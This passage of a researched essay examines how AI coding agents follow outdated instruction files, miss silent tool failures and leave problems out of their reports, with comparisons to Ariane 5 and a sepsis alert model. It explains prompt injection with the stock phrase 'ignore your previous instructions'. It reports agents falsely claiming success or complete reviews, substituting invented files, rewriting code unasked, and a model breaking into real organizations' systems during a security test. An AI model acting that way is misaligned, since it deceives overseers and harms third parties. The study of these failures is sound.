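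In some of those trials, the standard required better practices than the code used, so an agent could have followed the standard just by writing sensible code. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore also tested standards that required worse practices than the code used, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, instead of as whole cents. Agents still followed the standard.

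The researchers then compared three conditions, with ten trials each and 3,385 scored decisions in total.

| What the agent had | Decisions made the better way |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No standard, only code that showed the better form | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse form | 0% |

On these figures, correcting an outdated convention file recovers all of the good decisions, while deleting it recovers only a third. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deletion is better than leaving the file in place, but it would also remove any lines that are still true. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that after open-source projects adopted agents, code complexity rose by 27% in projects with AI configuration files and 53% in those without. More disciplined teams may be more likely to write such files, so this doesn't show that the files caused the difference.

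The 33% also makes it harder to explain why agents follow the file. Even when no standard competed with the surrounding code, the code did not determine most of the agents' decisions. Agents may therefore treat surrounding code as a weak guide to conventions even when nothing contradicts it.

### The ranking of instructions over tool output

Xu and Wu attribute the behavior to how the instructions and the code reach the model. Claude Code places CLAUDE.md in a user message right after the system prompt, with a preamble that tells the model to follow the instructions "exactly as written". Codex CLI also places AGENTS.md in a user message and labels it as instructions. The code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file, and it arrives as tool output.

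Model developers train models to rank these sources. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed such a ranking by analogy with operating systems, which let only trusted programs perform the most sensitive operations. Language models at the time treated every instruction as if it came from a trusted source, so an agent could open a web page containing the words "ignore your previous instructions" and obey them. Researchers call this attack prompt injection.

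Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, state the ranking precisely. The order is system, developer, user, tool. Start with B<sub>0</sub>, the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles in that order. If C<sub>i</sub> is the set of responses that the instructions of role *i* allow, then

B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ C<sub>i</sub> if the two sets overlap, and B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> if they don't

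If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model ignores the user's request. If the user asks for a poem instead, a response can satisfy both, and the model writes a poem that doesn't contain the PIN.

The ranking helps protect agents from attacks. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts of this kind while a second model generated new attacks. After training, it resisted 88.2% of attacks by human testers, up from 63.8%, and its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. If tool output could override instructions, much of this protection would be lost, because anyone who could place text in a repository or on a web page could redirect the agent.

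But the formula ranks instructions, and a line of code that calls `logging` isn't an instruction. It doesn't forbid `print()`, so it adds no set C<sub>i</sub> for the tool role, and the only remaining constraint comes from the instruction file. Under the formula, the agent should write `print()`, but the formula doesn't determine whether the line in the file is still true. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, made a similar distinction by requiring models to treat instructions inside tool output "as information rather than instructions to follow" (quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). Information can show that the reason for an instruction no longer holds, as the second reservation did for "cancel the reservation".

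Xu and Wu's explanation therefore assumes that training models to disregard instructions in tool output also makes them give less weight to facts they find there. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. As the explanation predicts, agents followed the file after noticing the conflict, and a sentence giving the code precedence reversed the result. But agents would do the same if they simply preferred explicit commands to examples, or if they read the file as what the team wants and the code as not yet updated to match. Claude Code's remark that existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md" fits the last possibility rather well. Xu and Wu say only that the result is "consistent with" their explanation.

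Mohammadi and colleagues' trials make the file's position look less decisive. Their tasks told agents to reread STYLE.md, so the standard apparently reached the model through a file-reading tool, just as the code did, yet agents still followed the standard over the code every time. This doesn't refute the explanation either, because the instruction to reread the file may have given the standard the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether agents followed the standard because of its authority, its written form or the order of reading.

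*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) placed conflicting rules in different parts of an agent's context. Across nine older models, rules in project files ranked equal to those in system prompts and user requests, and above those in tool and skill descriptions. This confirms that models give project files a lot of weight, but the experiment compared instructions only with other instructions, not with tool output.

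A more direct test would show agents the same outdated line once in the instruction message and once in the output of a tool, without telling them to read it. If the ranking is the cause, far fewer agents should follow the line when it appears in the tool output.

### One sentence that gives the code precedence

In the sentence they added to the user's own instruction file, Xu and Wu tell the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when a repository's documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency it found in its final reply. The model receives this sentence in the same message as the project's file, so the two have the same rank. The table compares each agent's 80 runs without the sentence to its 80 runs with it.

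| Result | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% → 94.4% | 0.8% → 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 → 80 | 2 → 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 → 0 | 20 → 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 → 80 | 63 → 80 |

Across both agents, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Runs with the sentence also took slightly less time. The change in Codex CLI's reports may be as valuable as the change in its code, because a team can use the reports to find stale lines it didn't already know about.

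The experiment didn't test the two parts of the sentence separately, so it is unclear whether an instruction to report conflicts would have stopped the rewrites by itself. That instruction probably wouldn't have made agents follow the code, since Claude Code already reported nearly every conflict without being told to and still followed the file.

The sentence also presupposes that the code is the current source, which was true in all 40 projects. An agent that always copied the code would have scored the same as one that worked out which source was current, so the result can't show that agents became better at recognizing outdated instructions.

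### When the file is newer than the code

Suppose a team is replacing `print()` with `logging` in a project of 12 modules. It first changed the instruction file to "Use logging for progress messages" and has since converted three modules. Someone then asks an agent for a new feature. Xu and Wu's study didn't include a project like this, so what follows is a prediction from their results.

Without the extra sentence, the agent will probably follow the file and use `logging`, as the team wants. If it is Codex CLI, it may also convert some of the nine old modules without being asked. With the sentence, the agent finds that most of the code uses `print()` despite the file's instruction to use `logging`, so it writes `print()`. The project now has ten modules to convert instead of nine, and the tests pass. If the agent opens only the three converted modules, it will see no disagreement and use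 `logging`. The result therefore depends on which files the agent reads. This couldn't happen in the study because the code in each project was consistent.

The second half of the sentence offers some protection, because the agent's reply should mention that the file and the code disagree, and a reviewer who knows about the migration can then correct the new module. But Xu and Wu advise teams to use these reports to correct their instruction files. A colleague who doesn't know about the migration could follow that advice and change the file back to `print()`, removing the only written record of the team's plan.

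Whether the sentence helps overall depends on how often the code, rather than the file, is current. Suppose agents choose between file and code at the rates Xu and Wu measured, regardless of which is right. If the code is current in 80% of conflicts, agents choose correctly about 21% of the time without the sentence and at least 73% of the time with it. If the code is current in only 20%, the figures are about 73% without the sentence and at most 25% with it. Agents do equally well with or without the sentence when the code is current in about half of conflicts. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, although a rewrite that breaks nine files is worse than one more module to convert.

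Nobody has measured that share for coding conventions, but Ghimire and Damian's results suggest that it varies a lot with the kind of line. When a file names a folder that doesn't exist, the repository is nearly always the better guide. But their checker flagged 51 import rules that the code violated from the start, and they confirmed 33 of these. It flagged only four that the code followed at first and broke later. An agent that followed the code over such rules would usually be following the older source. In the project that was removing MUI, it would find 132 examples of the library to copy.

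The repository's history can sometimes show which source is newer. In the MUI project, the number of forbidden imports later fell from 132 to 74, so the migration was clearly under way. In another project, a rule against a standard Go library for handling data had 107 violations when it was written and still had 107 at the end of the study. The team may not have started the migration or may have abandoned it, and the code looks the same either way. Ghimire and Damian suggest stating in the file which rules are goals, which is related to separating rules from descriptions.

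The same uncertainty arises when a company copies one instruction file to 40 repositories. If the file prescribes `print()` and a repository uses `logging`, `print()` may be a habit of the team that wrote the file, in which case the local code is the better guide. It may also be a standard the company wants every team to follow. The user-level sentence favors the code in both cases because it applies to every project the user opens.

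It would help little with the Friday prompt. People choose squash merging on GitHub, and usually no line in the repository's code contradicts "delete the branches already merged into main". The agent would find no disagreement between documentation and code, so it would have no reason to change what it does or report a conflict.

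## Why the failure goes unreported

In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code named the conflict in nearly every reply when an instruction file contradicted the code, but many failures come with no such warning. A person learns that an assumption was false only if a tool returns some sign of it, the agent treats the sign as a problem, and the agent mentions it in a report that somebody reads. Any of these steps can fail. A search may come back empty because it looked for the wrong thing, an object of the right type may be the wrong object, a failed command may return a success code, or the agent may work around a problem without mentioning it. Sometimes the instruction never reaches the model.

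### Empty results

In a repository that squashes branches when merging, the Friday prompt gets an empty list, just as it would if no branches were finished. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which proposes written contracts for company agents, distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed and one that returned outdated information. Under its contracts, an agent that lacks required evidence must hold back or pass the decision to a person. An empty result proves that nothing exists only if the source covers everything being searched for, and git's list doesn't cover squashed branches.

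Web services produce the same ambiguity. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) queried a commercial directory for people of a given seniority at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The term `vp` returned 28,417 people and `vice_president` returned none, but both responses carried the web's standard success code and no error. When the researchers wrote the range as "51-200" instead of the expected "51,200", the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range.

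Twelve models then received ordinary requests that required a department name. The service accepted at least 18 names, but its description gave only one example, "executive". No model chose an accepted name in 88 attempts. When looking for people in information security, some tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted name was `it`. The agent tried another value in 11 of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, and none of those 11 recovered. In 41% of the 94, it told the user that no such people existed, although it hedged some of these answers. In another 12%, it invented a figure.

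Listing the accepted names in the machine-readable part of the description reduced failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company whose gateway they used to reach these services, but their result still suggests how a copied skill could fail. A skill written for a data provider that uses the term `vp` would find no vice presidents at a provider that uses another term, and the agent might report that there are none.

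### The wrong object of the right type

When an agent chooses the right tool but applies it to the wrong person, document or event, the error is harder to notice than an empty result, which may look suspicious. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing Alex about a launch when several people had that name. The models never chose the wrong tool, but with the four methods that required them to act, they chose the wrong target in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs.

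That rate is partly due to the test itself, because some requests had no single right target and those four methods didn't let the models ask a question. The calendar tasks are better evidence, since the calendar contained enough information to identify the right event. When the models acted directly on the request, they chose the wrong event every time, often moving an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch itself. The calendar program didn't report an error, because both were valid events. The abandoned `main` branch and the second customer in Zhao and colleagues' experiment go unnoticed for the same reason.

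A partial list can also look complete, as with the lookup tools that cap their results. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) tested agent access to 15 scientific databases and confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but information or functions were missing. The loss occurred in the database's own interface in 52 cases and in the code connecting that interface to the agent in 25. The researchers tested for suspected faults, so these counts don't show how common the problem is. Their agent generally mentioned visible errors, such as an unavailable service, but often didn't mention that results might be cut off.

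### A test command that ran no tests

An error can also disappear before it reaches the agent. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines from the instruction files of active projects. Each line gave a path that was correct until the code moved, and stayed in its file through later edits.

One line in the AGENTS.md of pyflow, a program for analyzing Python code, gives the command `pytest tests/ifds` for a group of tests that moved to `tests/analysis/ifds` in July 2026. Another, in the Rust project aghub, lists the steps for adding a component and names a folder that has since moved. The third, in the machine-learning tool cog, names a file whose contents are now elsewhere.

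The researchers created 22 tasks by inserting small bugs that the projects' own tests could detect. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code, attempted three versions of each task, with the line outdated, corrected or removed. Each model attempted each version five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs.

One pyflow bug reversed a condition in the code. With the outdated line in place, a typical Sonnet run had six tool calls:

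1. The agent searched for the faulty code.
2. It read the file.
3. It fixed the condition.
4. It ran the documented test command and piped the output through `tail`, a program that prints only the last lines of its input. The folder no longer existed, so pytest ran no tests and returned an error code. But a shell normally reports the exit code of the last program in a pipe, and `tail` had worked, so the agent's tool reported success.
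5. It tried to run the tests again.
6. It tried once more, and this time the tests confirmed the fix.

With the corrected line, the agent made the same first three calls and then needed one more to check its work, compared with two when the line was removed. The fix passed the original tests in all three runs.

The printed output in step 4 showed that no tests had run, so an agent that read it could recover. Haiku also discarded the error message in 16 of its 38 runs that used the outdated path. In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the outdated line, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix tested nothing. This never happened with the corrected line.

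How often agents used an outdated path depended on the project and on what the researchers did with the line:

| Project and what the line gives | Left outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow, a test command | 78 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| aghub, steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| cog, the location of some code | 0 of 84 runs | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

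Agents used a line when their task led them to what the line described. Every pyflow fix ended with a test, but no cog task needed the file named in the outdated line. In aghub, agents nearly always went to the old folder when the bug report was vague. When the report named the faulty function and gave its correct location, Haiku still went to the old folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20.

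None of this affected task success. Agents fixed the pyflow bugs in 79 of 80 runs with each version of the line and succeeded in nearly every run in the other two projects. In four of the pyflow tasks, all 15 Sonnet runs produced exactly the same patch. The measurable difference was that Sonnet made about two more tool calls per pyflow run, 7.8 instead of 5.8. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference. The study covers only three lines and two models from one company.

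Correcting the line helped more than deleting it because the agents still needed the information. Without the test command, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests, and it used 7.8 calls, as many as with the outdated command. When the line was deleted in aghub, agents guessed the old folder from the code's structure in a quarter of the runs. Only the corrected line kept them from using the old path in every run.

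The missing folder produced an explicit message. If a few old tests had remained in `tests/ifds`, pytest would have run them and reported that they passed, and the agent would have had much less reason to look further. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured the effect of such a difference. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks while a program introduced one fault per run. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable runs without a fault, so some of the apparent detections were probably unrelated to the fault.

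Versions of the models built for longer reasoning noticed faults less often than the ordinary versions, by 9.3 percentage points on average. For one pair of models, Kraishan added an instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected. Detection of wrong values stayed about the same, at 60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may notice more.

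### Problems that agents leave out of their reports

An agent that notices a problem may still not report it. Mehtiyev and colleagues counted 133 runs in which an agent used an outdated path. In 130 of them, the agent later found the right place, usually by searching the repository, but only 21 final replies mentioned the outdated path or folder layout. No reply suggested correcting the line in the instruction file, and no agent edited such a file in any of the 732 runs. Leaving the file alone is defensible, since the agents' task was to fix a bug. But the next agent will encounter the same line, and the person who could correct it may never hear about the problem.

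Whether an agent reports a problem seems to depend on what it was doing when it found the problem. When the bug report was precise, Sonnet usually found that the pyflow folder was missing while checking its own fix, and it mentioned the missing folder in 17 of 20 runs. When the report was vague, it found this out earlier, while trying to reproduce the bug, and mentioned it in none of 20 runs. In those runs, the missing folder may no longer have seemed relevant by the time Sonnet wrote its reply. The two sets of runs also used different bugs, which could account for part of the difference.

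Agents also leave out more serious problems. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a planted file had the same name as a software library, so programs loaded the file instead of the library. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents showed some awareness of a risk in 46 of these, but only 13 final reports mentioned it. Three of those 13 falsely denied that the code had run, including one from a trial where it ran 19 times.

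A workaround can also replace the task itself. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that was asked to analyze a report but could not find it online. It wrote a substitute, analyzed that, and told the user that both files were saved. An agent could do the same if a copied instruction names a document from another company.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzed 9,876 customer-service conversations from eight model families. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, for example by announcing a refund that wasn't in the database. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. That check, which is missing when a prompt runs unattended on a Friday night, may explain much of the gap, though the tasks differed in other ways too.

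Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and report what they had covered. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. The combined share of incomplete reviews with either problem ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

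The researchers used large sets of files partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce this behavior, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work. They also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, where inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior found. This percentage doesn't show how many sessions had a false report.

### Rules that never reached the model

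In all these cases, the agent at least received its instructions. *Check what your agent actually receives* (Sarajčić, 2026) describes a company that spent about a year writing rules for its coding agents, such as how to handle failures and when to stop. An audit in August 2026 found that only one of the 31 rules reached the agents that built software. Those agents worked from a one-line prompt that named their role and asked for a result in a set format.

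Two unrelated changes had blocked both ways that rules could reach an agent. Most rules were in a definition file for each type of agent, and that file loaded only if the launching script received the agent's role name. When developers rewrote the program that started the agents, the new version didn't pass that name, so the script used its fallback, the short prompt, instead of the definition file.

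The other rules came from a folder that the project's CLAUDE.md imported, and that import had been broken since May. The folder's name began with an underscore, which can mark emphasis in Markdown, the file's format, so a formatting program put a backslash before it. This changed `_core` to `\_core`, and the import no longer found the folder.

Neither change caused an error. Sarajčić points out that a broken import stops a program's build, but a model that is missing a rule works without it. An observer can't distinguish this from a model that has the rule but doesn't follow it, so a developer might reword the rule more strongly, which would achieve nothing.

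To find the gap, the company put a different meaningless string in each instruction file and asked the model to list all the ones it could see. The model left out the string from the file behind the broken import. Asking the model whether it follows a rule is much less useful, because it will probably say yes.

### Scheduled runs marked as successful

People who don't read an agent's reports may still look at its status. According to Anthropic's documentation for scheduled tasks in Claude Code, a run in the task's history is labelled "Error" if it failed, "Cancelled" if it was cancelled, and neither if it succeeded. These outcomes describe how the session ended, "not whether Claude completed the work your prompt describes". Blocked network requests, missing tools and unfinished work appear only in the transcript.

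A run of the Friday prompt therefore counts as a success if the agent finds no branches in a repository that squash-merges, if it deletes `release/2.x`, or if it reports in its last message that its network settings blocked a company server it needed. A team with 40 repositories would have to open 40 transcripts every week to tell these runs apart from the ones that worked.

A scheduled task can also stop running. If its GitHub connection expires, Anthropic's service skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns the task off. Someone who watches only for failure reports could take their absence to mean that the task is working.

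AgentKit Works' *Why does my scheduled AI agent report success but do nothing?* describes a company that sells automation kits, where three scheduled jobs appeared healthy for days while writing nothing. Two jobs had recorded their scheduled run times instead of their actual ones, which were six and twelve hours later. The company's monitoring used these records to detect late jobs, so it missed both.

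### Checks that share the instruction's assumptions

That monitoring failed because it relied on the same wrong times as the jobs. The company with the lost rules had a similar problem. Its automatic check compared two of its instruction files and passed because they agreed, but neither file was reaching the model.

A check written together with an instruction tends to share its assumptions, so it passes in settings where those assumptions are false. Suppose the developer adds a line to the Friday prompt: "Afterwards, run `git branch --merged main` again and confirm that only main is left." This would catch a deletion that the server refused. But in a repository that squashes branches when merging, git still doesn't list the squashed branches, so the check passes while they remain. In the repository with `release/2.x`, the check passes because the agent has deleted that branch, and it would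 fail if the agent had correctly kept it.

If a check passes equally often whether the instruction's assumptions are true or false, a pass gives no information about them. In the earlier example of 40 repositories, the chance that an assumption is false would still be 22% after such a check passed. The developer may still feel more confident, because the same check worked well in the original setting, where the only mistakes left to catch were errors in carrying out the instruction.

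In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested what happens when an agent checks its answer against the same faulty evidence it used to produce it. They altered the output of data-analysis tools but left the source tables intact. In one task, the agent had to find the store with the highest revenue, and the tool returned the right amount, $450,000, with the wrong store's name. The agent could catch this error by looking up the store in the original table, but not by checking whether the amount was plausible. Across 118 tasks, altered output lowered a GPT model's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent software. When only the first output was wrong, retrying the task helped because the second attempt could get correct data. When later outputs could be wrong too, agents sometimes ran a new check and still gave the wrong answer.

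A second model that reviews the transcript can be misled in a similar way, because it sees the agent's own account of its work. Advani asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Given one false claim of success and one real success, the best judge would have picked out the false one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to take confident closing messages as evidence that the work was done, even when they had the full task specification. A simple statistical classifier reached 83% on tasks it had not seen. It had learned from conversations labeled partly by the final contents of the database, which the agent's wording could not change.

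A check on the Friday prompt also needs a source other than the commit history. GitHub's record of merged pull requests would show the squashed branches, but it would not protect `release/2.x`, which GitHub also records as merged if the team merges its fixes through pull requests.

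## Reused automations that failed outside their first setting

Long before language models, engineers encountered checks that shared the assumptions of the systems they checked. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. Its guidance unit had stopped working, and so had the backup, which ran the same software.

### Guidance software from Ariane 4

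According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Ariane 5 reused the guidance unit from the older Ariane 4 almost unchanged, especially its software. The unit measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the measurements to a main computer, which steers the engines.

The fault was in an alignment function, which finds north and the direction of gravity while the rocket stands on the pad. Its results are meaningless after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, in case the countdown was halted late. Normal alignment took 45 minutes or more, so keeping the function running let the launch team restart the countdown in time to use a short launch window. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature. The board presumed that the project kept it because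 nobody wanted to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

The function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer. The largest such integer is 32,767, and anything larger causes an error. The developers found seven variables that could cause this error, but protected only four to limit the processor's workload. The other three, including horizontal bias, seemed either physically limited or well within the safe range. Horizontal bias did stay within that range on Ariane 4's flight path.

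Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the engine-ignition command, the value passed the limit in the backup unit, which shut down as its specification required. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow and broke apart.

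The backup was useless because the designers had planned only for random hardware faults. If two units each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking during a flight, both will break in only one flight in a million. But these units ran the same program on the same flight path, so they failed together, switching themselves off while their hardware still worked.

The project had a predicted flight path for Ariane 5 that contradicted the assumption, but the partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's requirements. As a result, the supplier's rigorous tests never covered the path the unit would fly. Simulations of the complete flight did use that path, but with a software substitute for the unit. The project had originally planned to include the real unit, but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because it considered the unit already qualified. When investigators later ran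 the unit's software with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way.

Anyone who compared the flight path with the 16-bit limit could have found the fault. The partners had agreed on which variables to leave unprotected, but the source code didn't give the reasons, and the volume of documents hid them from outside reviewers.

### Would a written contract have helped?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the Ariane 5 crash a reuse error. The analysis behind the unprotected conversion was correct for Ariane 4, but the condition it relied on appeared nowhere in the code. They argued that every reusable component needs a contract, including a precondition that must be true before it runs. Here the precondition would have been `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. They thought this would probably have prevented the crash, mainly because a competent review team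 would have checked that Ariane 5 met it. Meyer had an interest in this conclusion because he had designed Eiffel, a programming language with built-in contracts.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, drew on experience with flight-control software to argue that the evidence didn't support this. The proposed precondition was wrong. It tested an integer, so the failed conversion from floating point would have happened before the check. It also had no lower limit, although a large negative number would cause the same error. The developers considered an overflow improbable, so they might not have written the condition at all. If they had, reviewers would have needed the flight path to evaluate it, and the partners had left that out. Turning the check on during tests would not have helped, because no test ran the unit on Ariane 5's path. Garlington argued that a test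 of the whole system would have exposed the fault without any change to the code.

A check during the flight might have made no difference. Jézéquel and Meyer conceded that performance limits would probably have ruled it out. Even if it had run, a violated precondition would have raised an error, and the specification required the unit to shut down after any error.

Ladkin (1998) reviewed both papers and classed the fault as a requirements error, as Garlington's argument implied. But Ladkin also thought the programming language was partly to blame, because a language that required programmers to mark an unhandled error would have drawn the safety examiners' attention to it.

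Jézéquel later defended a narrower claim. He wrote that contracts were neither necessary nor sufficient to save the rocket, but that engineers must check a component's specification before they reuse it in a new context. In comments on the same web page, Dewar, an advocate of the rival language Ada, accepted the value of clear interfaces but pointed out that almost any extra care in this area would have avoided the crash.

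The narrower claim holds up better against Garlington's objections, though a contract is still unlikely to cover a condition its author never considered. The Ariane developers had considered the limit, but nobody compared it with the new flight path. Whoever wrote the Friday prompt never thought about squash merging, so a contract written in the home repository would probably not have mentioned it.

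### A sepsis alert in other hospitals

Ariane's failure was obvious within a minute. An alert that fails to appear can go unnoticed for years.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hospitals can set it to alert staff when a score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that health systems commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

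The model relied on the doubtful assumptions that records mean the same thing in every hospital and that Epic's definition of sepsis matches the cases doctors want to catch. Epic had not used a clinical definition to label its cases. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Part of the score therefore reflected the doctor's existing suspicion, and the score could rise late in hospitals where doctors ordered antibiotics late.

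In the best-known outside test of Epic's sepsis prediction model, University of Michigan researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

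Results differed at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of that range may come from how researchers scored the model. For example, scoring each patient once tends to give a higher AUC than scoring each prediction.

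In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues reported results for both versions in 2026, using 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all tuned the new version. The table shows the new version's results, counting each encounter once.

| Result | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
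| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across those sites. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, are reasonably close to the outside results.

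A copied threshold could still fail. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer, and the software would report no error. Michigan's threshold of 14 would catch more cases at Emory but also cause more false alarms, which the staff would soon notice.

Even at the right threshold, missed cases are harder to notice than false alarms. With a threshold of 14, the model would flag about 800 of Michigan's 1,345 encounters with sepsis, along with about 5,300 encounters without it. Staff can learn from experience how often an alert is wrong. But the other 540 or so patients with sepsis would get no alert in time, and a nurse who sees no alert can't tell whether the patient is fine or the model has missed something. To find the missed cases, someone has to list the patients who developed sepsis and look up their earlier scores.

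These figures leave out some sepsis cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These exclusions removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Michigan had the highest share, so catching 60% of its remaining cases means catching only about 42% of all its cases.

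Every hospital had the records needed for this comparison, and Epic could have asked for them. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

### Security tests with a live internet connection

The sepsis model could not detect when it had missed a patient. In a series of security tests disclosed in 2026, AI models encountered plenty of evidence that their instructions were wrong, but most continued anyway.

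AI companies measure their models' hacking skills with exercises in which the model must find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computers. Most run without an internet connection, and the companies tell the model so in the prompt. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which that statement was false. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments, and some machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

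The false statement led to the more dangerous assumption that everything the model could reach was part of the exercise. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. In four incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations.

Neither company noticed at the time. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a similar breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. It didn't find a fourth, from January, until August. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins either. If a model had asked its operators whether it was online, they might at first have repeated the false statement, but the question could also have led somebody to check.

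In September, Anthropic published an assessment of how the models had treated the evidence. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Early on, the model noted in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be an actual attack, but it then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

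Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of the model, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1% of them.

Anthropic also restarted the run from chosen points with altered evidence. In reruns that began just before the model committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, with or without the stronger signs. This resembles Claude Code's behavior with outdated instruction files. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route.

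A reminder of the task's limits became less effective within three turns. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. If this holds more generally, a warning at the top of a prompt may have little effect by the time a long run reaches the step it was meant for.

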